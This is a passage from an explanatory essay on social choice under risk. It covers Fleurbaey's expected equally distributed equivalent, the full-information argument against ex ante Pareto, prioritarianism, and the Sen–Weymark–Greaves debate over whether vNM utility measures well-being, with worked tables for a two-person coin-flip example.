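Fleurbaey constructs such a rule in *Assessing risky social situations*. He first explains why he wouldn't simply apply inequality aversion to expected utilities. In his example, climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse. Both scenarios leave the distribution of well-being much worse than it would have been without climate change. But each person could gain or lose, so it is possible that nobody's expected utility falls. In that case, an ex ante egalitarian has to call climate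 change harmless, while knowing that they will call it a catastrophe whichever scenario occurs.

To exclude this, Fleurbaey starts from state dominance, the principle that Diamond's preference for B violates, and adds two limited Pareto conditions:

- *Pareto for equal risk*: if two prospects both leave everyone equally well off whatever happens, and everyone prefers the first, then the first is better.
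- *Pareto for no risk*: if everyone is better off in one certain outcome than in another, the first is better.

Pareto for equal risk is the part of ex ante Pareto that an egalitarian has no reason to reject. Fleurbaey argues that when everyone is sure to share the same fate, the population is like a single person taking a risk.

These conditions almost determine how society must handle risk. The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. If we replace each outcome of a prospect with its equivalent, dominance implies that the new prospect is as good as the old one, provided the social ranking is continuous. Everyone always has the same utility in the new prospect, so Pareto for equal risk requires society to rank it by the expected utility that everyone shares. Society must therefore rank all prospects by their *expected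 equally distributed equivalent*. Fleurbaey derives the use of an expected value from respect for people's attitudes to risk when they are all in the same position, rather than assuming it.

A standard formula for the equivalent is

e(u₁, …, uₙ) = φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n],

where φ is a concave function such as the square root. We apply φ to each person's utility, take the average and then undo φ. For two people and the square root, the equivalent is ((√u₁ + √u₂)/2)². The four prospects then score as follows.

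| Prospect | Equivalent on heads | Equivalent on tails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fixed inequality) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B (coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C (shared fate) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D (equal share) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This rule differs from the sum of square roots only in undoing φ before taking the expectation, but that changes the ranking considerably. C now ranks above B, as an ex post egalitarian wants. C and D are equally good, because they involve no inequality and Ann and Bob are indifferent between them. Society also no longer replaces C with 0.3 for each person. The rule adds no value for the fair chance in B, so Diamond's objection still applies. Fleurbaey assumes that the utilities already include any value of a fair lottery.

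The difference between B and C matters for safety policy. If a utility of 0 means death, Fleurbaey's rule treats B, which is certain to kill one person, as worse than C, which has an even chance of killing both. People who fear catastrophes often consider C worse. Fleurbaey suggests that they are thinking of the danger to later generations, which his model excludes by counting everyone the risk could affect.

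### What the rule costs

Under the square-root version of the rule, B scores 0.25, so society prefers any certain outcome that gives Ann and Bob equal utilities above 0.25. If the alternative gives each of them 0.4, society chooses it, even though both prefer the coin flip in B, which gives each an expected utility of ½.

Society would give up just as much to avoid A, since it also prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (1, 0). An egalitarian can argue that if equality is worth this much when we know Ann will win, it can't be worth less merely because we don't yet know who will win. But the cases differ in that Bob objects to A, while nobody objects to B.

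How much people lose also depends on how much of their lives society evaluates at once. Suppose Ann and Bob face B a hundred times and their utilities simply add up. If society judges each toss by itself, it always chooses 0.4 for each, and both end up with 40. If it flips the coin every time, they expect 50 each, and there is a 94% chance that both finish with more than 40. The whole series of flips has an expected equivalent of about 49.9, so a society that applies the same rule to the series chooses to flip. An ex post egalitarian should therefore apply the rule to whole lives. Doing so limits the conflict with unanimous preferences to risks that are too large or too rare to average out.

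Health is one such risk. Fleurbaey considers people who don't yet know how healthy they will be and can buy insurance at a fair price. If an extra pound is worth as much to them in sickness as in health, they will not insure. Those who fall ill are then worse off than the rest, and an ex post egalitarian wants to transfer money to them. Everyone would have voted against this transfer in advance, but many egalitarians will still think it right. This suggests that overriding a unanimous preference is not always as objectionable as it sounds.

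A variant of the rule overrides people's preferences less often. Fleurbaey considers prospects with *no reranking*, in which Ann is never better off than Bob in one state and worse off in another. Suppose a coin flip gives (4, 0) on heads and (4, 4) on tails, and the alternative is (3.9, 1.9) for certain. Ann and Bob both prefer the flip, which gives them expected utilities of 4 and 2. The square-root equivalent is nevertheless higher for the certain option, by 2.81 to 2.5. If society instead uses rank weights, with the lower utility counting twice, it also prefers the flip, by 2.67 to 2.57.

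Fleurbaey proves that a rule always respects people's preferences over such prospects, and satisfies dominance, anonymity and continuity, exactly when it weights utilities by rank in each outcome and then takes the expectation. The weights can favour the worst-off as strongly as we like. But these rules can still override a unanimous preference for B, because the coin in B decides who comes out ahead. If the lower utility counts twice as much as the higher, B is worth only 0.33, so society chooses 0.4 for each person.

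### Why unaffected people matter

Suppose now that only Ann has a choice. She can have a utility of ½ for certain or flip a coin for 1.1 or 0. She prefers the flip, which has an expected utility of 0.55. Bob's utility is the same whatever she does. If it is 0, the flip has an expected square-root equivalent of 0.138 and the certain option has 0.125, so society approves of the flip. If Bob's utility is ½, the flip has 0.45 and the certain option has 0.5, so society disapproves of the flip.

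If the rule added up a separate term for each person, Bob's term would be the same under both options and cancel out. Fleurbaey's rule instead combines Ann's utility with Bob's before taking the expectation, so Bob's utility affects how much her gains and losses count. If Bob's utility is ½, the flip moves Ann from equality with him to either above or below him, but if it is 0, she can't fall below him.

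Fleurbaey points out that, in real life, the only people who face no risk are the dead. His rule implies that whether we should accept a risk today can depend on how well past generations lived. Leaving the dead out would make the evaluation depend on when we make it, which he calls a deep failure of rationality.

The obvious repair is to extend Pareto for equal risk to subgroups. If some people share a risk that they all want to take, and everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk, society should approve. Fleurbaey shows that this modest requirement is incompatible with valuing equality. Compare three prospects:

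| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ann gambles alone | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) | (2.01, 2) |
| Both share a gamble | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) | (1.99, 1.99) |

Ann's solo gamble is better than no gamble, because she prefers it and Bob is unaffected. No gamble is better than the shared gamble, because both prefer it. By transitivity, the solo gamble is better than the shared one. But on heads the shared gamble gives 2.99 to each instead of 4.01 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and on tails it gives 0.99 to each instead of 0.01 to Ann and 2 to Bob. Anyone willing to give up 0.03 of total utility for equality will prefer the shared gamble's outcome in both cases, so by dominance they must rank the shared gamble at least as high as the solo one.

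Fleurbaey proves that dominance and the subgroup condition together imply a weighted sum. The result is stronger than Harsanyi's because it doesn't assume expected utility for society and uses only a small part of ex ante Pareto. It is also harder for an egalitarian to dismiss, because members of a subgroup that shares a risk all win or all lose, whereas in B we know that someone will lose out to someone else. Fleurbaey accepts that this is a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general.

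Fleurbaey replies first that, under the rank-weighted rules, unaffected people make a difference only if the risk could change who is better off than whom. If future generations are certain to live better than their ancestors, society lets them take whatever risks they want. It becomes more cautious only when bad luck might leave them worse off than their ancestors, which he notes resembles familiar principles of sustainability. He also thinks that ignoring the dead would cause little inconsistency in practice, since few decisions affect only future generations. Finally, he argues that a risk that creates regrettable inequality may still be better than the realistic alternative, which could be to make everyone equally miserable by preventing them from doing what they want.

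The reply about sustainability explains why the level of past generations might matter, but it doesn't address the case of Ann and Bob. If Bob is a stranger on another continent, it is odd that his standard of living decides whether Ann may take a risk with her own.

*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that a rule of Fleurbaey's kind can ignore the utilities of the dead only if it is either utilitarian or of a special multiplicative form, which is compatible with inequality aversion only if utilities stay within certain limits. One example of the multiplicative form is the geometric mean, √(u₁u₂) for two people, which requires all utilities to be positive. If Bob is dead, his utility multiplies the value of every option by the same number, so it can't change their order. But his existence still matters, because Ann's utility enters through a square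 root when there are two people and through a higher root when there are more. Society therefore becomes more cautious about Ann's risks as the number of the dead increases.

### Deciding as if fully informed

So far the case for overriding people's preferences rests on the appeal of dominance. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue directly that unanimous preferences over prospects lack the authority that ex ante Pareto gives them.

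In their main example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). Another would leave one child with excellent sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each child is equally likely to get the better outcome. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so a guardian who cared only about Adam would choose it, as would one who cared only about Bill.

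Teresa is an egalitarian. If she knew which child would keep excellent sight, she would prefer 0.8 for each to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. (This takes more inequality aversion than the square root has. With ρ = 2 in the isoelastic family, the unequal outcome is as good as 0.788 each.) Her reasoning then runs as follows:

1. If the second medicine would cure Adam, she would choose the first medicine if she knew this.
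2. If the second medicine would cure Bill, she would also choose the first medicine if she knew this.
3. So she already knows what she would choose with full information.
4. When we know what we would choose with full information, we should choose it.

She should therefore give both children the first medicine, although both guardians would ask for the second. Harsanyi's official used the same kind of reasoning to conclude that B has no advantage over A, but here that reasoning counts against Harsanyi's own Pareto condition.

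Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that the guardians' agreement carries little weight because it depends on their ignorance. Suppose Teresa knows that the second medicine will cure Adam and the guardians don't. She couldn't justify that choice to Bill by saying that his guardian had approved it. In the original case she doesn't know which guardian is mistaken, but she knows that one of them is. Economists already distrust agreement that comes from conflicting beliefs. In *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2016) describe a duel that both parties want because each expects to win. Adam's and Bill's guardians, by contrast, agree on all the probabilities, but Fleurbaey argues that this doesn't make their agreement decisive.

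*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a related problem. A person's expected utility depends on how we pick that person out. Under B, Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of ½, but one of them is also "the person who will lose the toss", who has an expected utility of 0. B is therefore better for everyone than 0.4 each if we list the people as Ann and Bob, but not if we list them as the winner and the loser. Ex ante Pareto could require a prospect to be better for everyone under every way of picking people out, or under at least one. The paper finds the first reading more promising and argues that the second turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. On the first reading, ex ante Pareto no longer favours B over 0.4 each.

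### Replies to the full-information argument

A utilitarian will reject the argument's first step. The unequal outcome has a total utility of 1.65 and the equal one has 1.6, so someone behind a veil of ignorance would choose the unequal one even without a lottery. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve set this response aside because they think reasoning from behind the veil leaves out the separateness of persons. An egalitarian can thus learn from their argument which of Harsanyi's premises to give up, but the argument gives a utilitarian no reason to value equality.

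Someone who values fair chances may respond that the lottery treats the children fairly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this by making the chance part of the outcome, as Broome does. Teresa then compares an outcome in which both children have considerable impairments with one in which one child is cured and the other, who had an equal chance of the cure, is severely impaired. If the equal chance sufficiently makes up for the inequality, she should choose the lottery, and would still choose it with full information.

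Another reply appeals to autonomy. If Adam and Bill were adults who both wanted the second medicine, it says, Teresa would have no business refusing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that deferring to uninformed preferences may not promote autonomy, and that autonomy protects only the choices a person has a right to make. The medicine belongs to Teresa, so her refusal takes no such choice away from them. This second answer works well for a private benefactor but is less convincing for a government, which spends its citizens' money and often restricts what they may do with their own.

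Teresa's position would also change if Adam and Bill had appointed her to act for them. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for all women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms of screening slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Yet screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for a patient shouldn't recommend something that she can expect to make her worse off. But they argue that public officials also have a duty of distributive justice. Officials could, for example, move resources from services that benefit every woman a little to better screening equipment, so that screening became worthwhile for each patient. That might be right even if the whole package left each woman with slightly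 lower expected utility than no screening.

The argument doesn't apply when full information could favour either option. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would choose the second medicine if she knew it would cure him and the first if she knew it wouldn't. The same is true if both children are certain to have the same outcome. In these cases Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it reasonable to maximise expected utility, in line with Pareto for equal risk. They also don't regard expected well-being as worthless in general. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, a later paper on choices that affect who will exist, they argue that we should distribute a combination of final and expected well-being.

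### Priority under risk

*Ex post prioritarians* reject ex ante Pareto for a different reason. They think a gain matters more if its recipient is badly off, and that how badly off people are depends on what actually happens to them. Someone who ends up at 0 is badly off even if their expected utility was ½. On this view, society should therefore maximise the expected sum of a concave function of each person's utility, such as its square root. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and Matthew Adler among those who deny the Pareto principle for prospects but keep it for outcomes.

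This gives a new answer to the problem with C. We criticised the sum of square roots for choosing 0.3 each over C when no inequality was at stake. A prioritarian makes that choice because C might leave both people at 0 and they give extra weight to benefits at that level, not because they claim to be reducing inequality.

The same reasoning applies if Ann is the only person in the world. She prefers an even chance of 1 or 0 to a certain 0.3, but the prioritarian chooses 0.3 for her, since √0.3 is about 0.55 and the gamble's expected square root is only 0.5. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it is reasonable to follow Ann's expected utility here, because nobody else's interests compete with hers. Ann is weighing her own possible gains against her own losses, so the special concern for the worse off that is called for when different people's gains and losses conflict does not apply. The prioritarian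 must say that morality requires more caution than Ann's considered self-interest does, even when only her interests are at stake.

Under prioritarianism, by contrast, the utilities of strangers and the dead don't affect the ranking of options that leave those utilities unchanged, because each person's utility contributes a separate term. The table compares the three approaches.

| | Plain sum | Sum of square roots, averaging social welfare | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
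|---|---|---|---|
| B or 0.4 each? | B | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| C or 0.4 each? | C | 0.4 each | C |
| Can an unaffected person's utility change the ranking? | No | No | Yes |

Fleurbaey's theorem about subgroups explains why no column combines the egalitarian answer about B with the utilitarian answers in the other two rows. A rule that both ignored unaffected people and respected shared risks would satisfy the subgroup condition. That condition and dominance together imply a weighted sum, which can't reflect a preference for equality.

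### How much equality a small violation buys

As we saw, an egalitarian can't gain much equality by relaxing ex ante Pareto only a little. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* quantifies this. Suppose that society still maximises expected utility and that, whenever everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, society ranks it no more than ε below the other on society's own utility scale. Then some weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, differs from society's utility by at most ε/2 for every prospect. In many standard settings, the distance from society's utility to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation of ex ante Pareto.

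To check this for Ann and Bob, let their utilities range from 0 to 1, and let society's utility be 0 at the outcome (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Each rule in the table violates ex ante Pareto most by preferring D to B, although Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two.

| Society maximises the expected value of | Value of (1, 0) | Largest violation | Distance from nearest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
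| Average utility | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average with the lower utility counting twice | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Square-root equivalent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Utility of the worse-off person | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

D is worth 0.5 in every row, so the largest violation is also the amount by which society prefers (½, ½) to (1, 0). These must be equal because, by independence and anonymity, B is worth exactly as much as A. Society would therefore give up as much to avoid B as to avoid the inequality in A.

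The result also limits what a moderate egalitarian has to give up. If the largest violation is 0.02 and the nearest weighted sum is the average, society can never make both Ann and Bob give up more than 0.02 of expected utility. Society may still rank two prospects differently from a utilitarian if their average utilities differ by less than 0.02, and many real policies are that close. When the difference is larger, it will choose as a utilitarian would.

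The rank-weighted rules respect unanimous preferences whenever a risk doesn't change who is better off, which may cover a large share of practical decisions. Society therefore overrules everyone in fewer cases, but in a case like B the violation is still as large as the preference for equality requires.

The theorem places no restriction on social rankings if ε is as large as the whole range of society's utility, since any ranking then passes the test. It also applies only to people who follow Harsanyi in keeping expected utility for society, not to those who follow Diamond in giving up independence.

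## Whether utility in the theorem measures well-being

An egalitarian might accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still deny that they lead to utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of people's *well-being*, whereas the theorem requires society to maximise a weighted sum of their *vNM utilities*. If vNM utility rises ever more slowly as well-being increases, maximising the weighted sum favours an equal distribution of well-being. Sen's imaginary speaker could therefore satisfy the rationality postulates on Sundays and still prefer the more equal state.

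### The objection of Sen and Weymark

We measured Ann's vNM utilities by asking which gambles she would accept. Suppose her utility is 0 for no money, 0.4 for $500 and 1 for $1,000. An even chance of $1,000 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, so she prefers it to $500 for certain. The second $500 adds 0.6 to her utility and the first adds only 0.4, but that doesn't by itself show that the second $500 does more for her than the first.

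Her choices don't justify that conclusion. If we replace the utility of every prospect with its square root, $500 has a utility of 0.63, the gamble 0.71 and $1,000 has 1. She still ranks the prospects in the same order, but now the first $500 adds 0.63 and the second adds 0.37. Mongin and Pivato, who discuss a choice between the same amounts, point out that the vNM numbers carry information about her attitude to risk but not about how intensely she prefers one outcome to another.

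The same is true of the social ranking. If we describe Ann and Bob by the square roots of their vNM utilities, Harsanyi's sum becomes a sum of squares, but society's choices stay the same. The economist John Weymark developed this point in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). He concluded that the linearity of a social welfare function is meaningless because it depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

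Sen's objection is about what the numbers measure. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote his complaint that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare could be the sum. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham were not thinking about gambles when they proposed to add up happiness. Part of the confusion arises because economists use "utility" both for the numbers that represent choices and for how well a person's life goes. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome advises philosophers to drop the second use because it leads to mistakes.

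Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted society to choose exactly as a utilitarian would while refusing to call people's vNM utilities their welfare, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He was right that renaming the numbers changes no choices, so an egalitarian who accepts the premises must still be indifferent between A (fixed inequality), B (coin flip), C (shared fate) and D (equal share). But Sen was asking whether those choices are utilitarian or egalitarian, and that depends on whether vNM utilities measure welfare.

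Mongin and Pivato also warn against overstating the objection. The axioms of expected utility theory leave open whether vNM utility measures well-being. A critic needs a separate argument to show that it does *not*, and Mongin and Pivato think some critics have drawn that conclusion just because the axioms leave the question open.

### When utility is the square root of well-being

Suppose we can measure well-being and compare it between people, and that everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people each have a well-being of 5 with one in which they have 10 and 0. Total well-being is 10 in both. The vNM utilities sum to 4.47 in the first and 3.16 in the second, so Harsanyi's society prefers the equal outcome.

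Earlier, a society that maximised the expected sum of the square roots of people's vNM utilities was more cautious than its members and violated ex ante Pareto. Here, the square root is already part of how Ann and Bob judge their own prospects. The table restates A, B and D in terms of well-being and adds a prospect that divides A's total well-being equally.

| Prospect | Well-being on heads | Well-being on tails | Expected vNM utilities | Sum |
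|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fixed inequality) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B (coin flip) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| D (equal share) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) | (½, ½) | 1 |
| Equal division | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |

Society prefers equal division to A, although total well-being is the same. It also prefers equal division to B, but so do Ann and Bob, because neither likes risking their well-being on a coin toss. Society finds D as good as A, so it is willing to give up half of total well-being for equality. Yet it respects every unanimous preference, and it satisfies the rationality postulates because it maximises the expected value of a single quantity.

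### The match between risk and inequality

This society can't choose how much it dislikes inequality. Suppose it compares well-being of 100 for Ann and 36 for Bob with some equal level for both. With square-root utilities, each finds 64 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of 100 or 36, because (10 + 6)/2 = 8, the square root of 64. Both are therefore indifferent between (64, 64) and a coin flip between (100, 36) and (36, 100). The same steps that earlier showed (10, 10) to be as good as (14, 6) now show that society must find (64, 64) as good as (100, 36).

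Ann would give up 4 of an expected 68 units to avoid the risk, so society must be willing to give up 4 of an average 68 units to avoid the inequality. The argument works for any pair of levels. Broome calls this a "remarkable link" between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality, and says that establishing it was Harsanyi's original purpose.

Suppose an egalitarian thinks that 64 is too high, and that (100, 36) is only as good as 60 each. Society then prefers 62 each to (100, 36), and by independence it also prefers 62 each to the coin flip. But Ann and Bob each find the flip as good as 64, so they both prefer it to 62. The egalitarian must again give up either ex ante Pareto or one of the rationality postulates.

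A classical utilitarian has the opposite problem. If society ranks outcomes by total well-being, (100, 36) is as good as 68 each. By independence, the flip is also as good as 68 each, so society prefers it to 66 each. But Ann and Bob would both rather have 66 for certain. If people are averse to risk in well-being, then the classical utilitarian is the one who can't satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

One might want society to be more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk because Ann weighs her own gains against her own losses when she gambles, whereas society may benefit her at Bob's expense. Algander and Reisner (2016), in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, describe an influential version of this argument by the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. Otsuka and Voorhoeve claim that maximising one person's expected utility is always permissible when nobody else is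 involved, but that we may favour the worse off when several people's interests compete, even if this lowers the total. If so, a theory that treats the two cases alike misses something important. *In Defence of the Priority View* replies that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible response to the separateness of people, and that the argument against it ultimately relies on an intuition that isn't decisive. Anyone who shares Otsuka and Voorhoeve's intuition, and measures utility by well-being, has a reason to reject the match between social aversion to inequality and individual aversion to risk, and with it one of Harsanyi's premises.

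The match also requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk in well-being. Suppose Ann's vNM utility is the square root of her well-being but Bob's is proportional to his. By anonymity, 100 for Ann and 36 for Bob must be exactly as good as the reverse. If we weight Ann's utility by 1, Bob's weight must be 1/16, because 10 + 36/16 and 6 + 100/16 are both 12.25. But with that weight, 100 for Ann and 64 for Bob scores 14 while the reverse scores 14.25, so no weight works for every pair of well-being levels.

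Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a general proof and call this uniformity incredible. People certainly seem to differ in how much risk they will accept. One might reply that they differ only in how they feel about risking money, or that some of them misjudge what is good for them. The second reply makes the theorem about what is good for people rather than what they prefer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk treat it this way from the start, as does Broome, but this weakens Harsanyi's defense of the individualism postulate, which appeals to individual preferences.

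### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Harsanyi's conclusion would be utilitarian after all if vNM utility were a linear function of well-being, that is, well-being times a positive constant plus another constant. This linearity follows from what Broome named *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, after the 18th-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. The hypothesis is that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected well-being. Expected well-being then ranks the person's prospects correctly, as expected vNM utility does, and we saw at the outset that any two scales with this property differ only in their zero and unit.

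The hypothesis seems implausible at first. It implies that a guaranteed well-being of 50 is no better for Ann than a coin flip between 100 and 0, but someone with a decent life would often be sensible to refuse such a gamble.

Broome replies that the objection assumes we already know what 50 and 100 mean. He sets out his view in a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's collection *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008). Suppose a person ranks life A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C. Two chances of falling from B to C then balance one chance of rising from B to A. Broome thinks it natural to conclude that the rise is twice as large as the fall, much as we conclude that an object weighs two pounds if it balances two one-pound weights. We could define weight as the square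 of what the scales show, but that would be inconvenient.

On this approach, Ann's refusal of the coin flip only shows that we numbered her lives wrongly. If she finds the middle life better than an even chance of the other two, it lies more than halfway up the scale. Broome grants that if we had a clear prior idea of amounts of well-being, we could use it against this construction, but he doubts that we have one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still doesn't accept their proposal as an answer to the objection.

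Gustafsson and Kowalczyk ask which attitude to risk in well-being everyone should have, given that anonymity requires it to be the same for all. There are many degrees of risk aversion and risk seeking, but only one neutral attitude, which gives possible gains the same weight wherever they occur on the scale. They suggest that this symmetry favours neutrality.

The difficulty is that whether someone is neutral or averse to risk depends on the scale. If Ann is neutral to risk in a quantity, she is averse to risk in its square. So the argument from symmetry needs a scale of well-being chosen on other grounds, and Broome doubts that we have one. An egalitarian can also draw the opposite conclusion, that if it is incredible that everyone should have the same attitude to risk, this is some evidence against the premises that require it.

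Fleurbaey and Mongin try to establish the link without assuming it. They imagine an observer who ranks certain outcomes by total well-being, as Bentham would have, and suppose that this ranking can be extended to prospects in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, the extended ranking is then also a weighted sum of vNM utilities. The two sums must agree about certain outcomes, so for Ann and Bob

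f(w₁ + w₂) = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are their levels of well-being, f is an increasing function, and f₁ and f₂ turn well-being into weighted vNM utility. If we move a unit of well-being from Ann to Bob, the left side doesn't change. On the right, Bob's term must therefore rise by as much as Ann's falls, whatever their levels were. That is possible only if a unit of well-being adds the same amount of utility at every level, so vNM utility is linear in well-being. Square roots fail the test because moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) keeps the total at 10 but lowers their sum.

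With utility linear in well-being, every observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of well-being. The proof requires continuous functions and enough variety in the available combinations of well-being, and equal weights still require anonymity. Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism was incomplete but not flawed. They think critics should now attack his premises directly, as Diamond did.

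The weak point is the supposition that a classical utilitarian can satisfy the premises. Sen could deny this, though Harsanyi hardly could. It is false if people are averse to risk in well-being, as the choice between the coin flip and 66 each illustrates. The theorem therefore establishes that classical utilitarianism is compatible with Harsanyi's premises only if vNM utility is linear in well-being. Someone confident that it isn't linear can use the theorem to argue against classical utilitarianism.

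Broome has another argument that doesn't depend on which scale is most natural. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) extends the theorem's reasoning from different people to different times in a person's life, and uses the two together to support Bernoulli's hypothesis.

### Is there a fact about the scale?

The philosopher Hilary Greaves goes further than Broome in defending Harsanyi. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), she argues that before the 1940s the word "well-being" had no settled meaning that determined which scale was correct. If so, Sen asked Harsanyi to prove that vNM utility matches a quantity nobody had specified.

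Greaves compares this to moving cubic boxes. We can see which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. These differ, since doubling the side gives four times the face area and eight times the volume. Whether a box twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide therefore depends on which we mean. Likewise, Newton's followers used "mass" without distinguishing between two quantities that differ in the theory of relativity, and later physicists had to choose one. On this view, Harsanyi made the word "well-being" more precise and then showed that, if his premises are true, so is a form of utilitarianism.

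Greaves supports this with a general account of how words get their meanings. A good interpretation of a word should make most of what people say with it true or at least reasonable, and should pick out a fairly natural quantity. The vNM scale does well by the first standard because it comes from judgments about which prospects are better for a person, so it reflects how much differences matter. It also does better by the second standard than its square or square root, which seem less natural. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either already referred to a scale that agrees with vNM utility or was indeterminate between such a scale and others. Harsanyi did nothing wrong in either case. Greaves also rejects Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof as an answer to Sen, because they add a second measure of well-being without saying what it is.

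We can test this view by asking whether any other method yields a definite scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list six, and Greaves discusses some of the same ones. For each of these methods and for the method of gambles, the table gives the condition under which a life or state x counts as halfway between a neutral one and a good one.

| Method | Evidence that x is halfway | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
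| Gambles | x is as good as an even chance of good or neutral | People should be neutral about risk in well-being |
| Time trade-off | Two years in x are as good as one good year | Well-being adds up over time |
| Person trade-off | Moving two people from neutral to x is as good as moving one from neutral to good | Moral value is the sum of well-being |
| Goods trade-off | x is as good as half the pleasure of the good life, with achievement at zero | Each kind of good contributes independently |
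| Noticeable steps | x is half as many just-noticeable increases in pleasure above neutral as the good state | Well-being is pleasure, and all steps are equal |
| Physiology | x has half the relevant hormone level or firing rate | Well-being is pleasure, and equal physical changes matter equally |
| Ranking changes | Going from neutral to x is as good as going from x to good | We can rank changes consistently |

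These methods can disagree. Suppose a patient finds ten years with a chronic illness as good as seven healthy years. The time trade-off then gives a year with the illness 0.7 of the value of a healthy one. Suppose also that she would accept a treatment that restores her health only if the risk of immediate death were at most 10%. The method of gambles then gives a year with the illness 0.9 of the value of a healthy one. She is averse to risk in well-being if it is measured on the time scale, as Sen's objection allows, but neutral by definition if it is measured on the scale of gambles.

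The time trade-off can't settle the disagreement, because she may value each extra year less the longer she lives. Health economists have used versions of both this method and the person trade-off, but the person trade-off assumes that moral value is a sum of well-being, so it can't settle the dispute either. The methods based on pleasure have a different fault. Greaves considers one that counts the distinct levels of happiness between two states. There could be many more levels between two states high on the scale than between two lower states that we would ordinarily judge to be about as far apart, so the count need not measure how much a change matters.

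The most serious rival is ranking changes in a person's condition, because it assumes nothing about risk, time or other people. Suppose we judge that going from severe to moderate illness is a greater improvement than going from moderate illness to full health. If we could make enough such judgments consistently, they would fix a scale of well-being up to its zero and unit. Sen's speaker seems to have something like this in mind, since he explains his numbers as his views about welfare levels and the gaps between them. We could then check whether a person's vNM utilities follow the scale, so Sen's demand for an argument would be meaningful.

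Greaves accepts some judgments of this kind. She calls it a platitude that $100 improves the life of someone on the breadline more than the life of someone already comfortable. Such platitudes rule out scales on which the comfortable person gains more, but they are too rough to determine whether a state is 0.7 or 0.9 of the way from neutral to good. If our rankings of changes are precise and we can make them without tacitly imagining gambles, Bernoulli's hypothesis is a substantive claim that could be false. If they are rough, several scales fit them about equally well and Greaves is largely right.

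Even then, only the dispute about the *word* is verbal. We still have to choose how much society should give up to avoid inequality, compared with how much people would give up to avoid a corresponding risk to themselves. In the earlier example, whether society prefers 62 each to the coin flip doesn't depend on the scale we use to describe the outcomes.

### Which egalitarian views this helps

Prioritarians, who care how badly off people are in absolute terms, can keep all of Harsanyi's premises if each person's vNM utility is a concave function of their well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, raising one person's well-being from 0 to 1 adds as much to the social total as raising another's from 9 to 16. Society gives this priority to the worse off without transforming people's vNM utilities, whereas prioritarians who reject ex ante Pareto apply a concave function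 to those utilities.

But this version of priority depends on how we measure well-being. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, challenges the view that equal improvements matter less the better off a person is. On a vNM scale, Harsanyi's premises and anonymity require equal improvements to matter equally, so the worse off get no priority. On a scale where people count as averse to risk, the worse off do get priority, but only as much as each person would want for their own sake. Someone who thinks morality demands more concern for the badly off than prudence does will find this too little.

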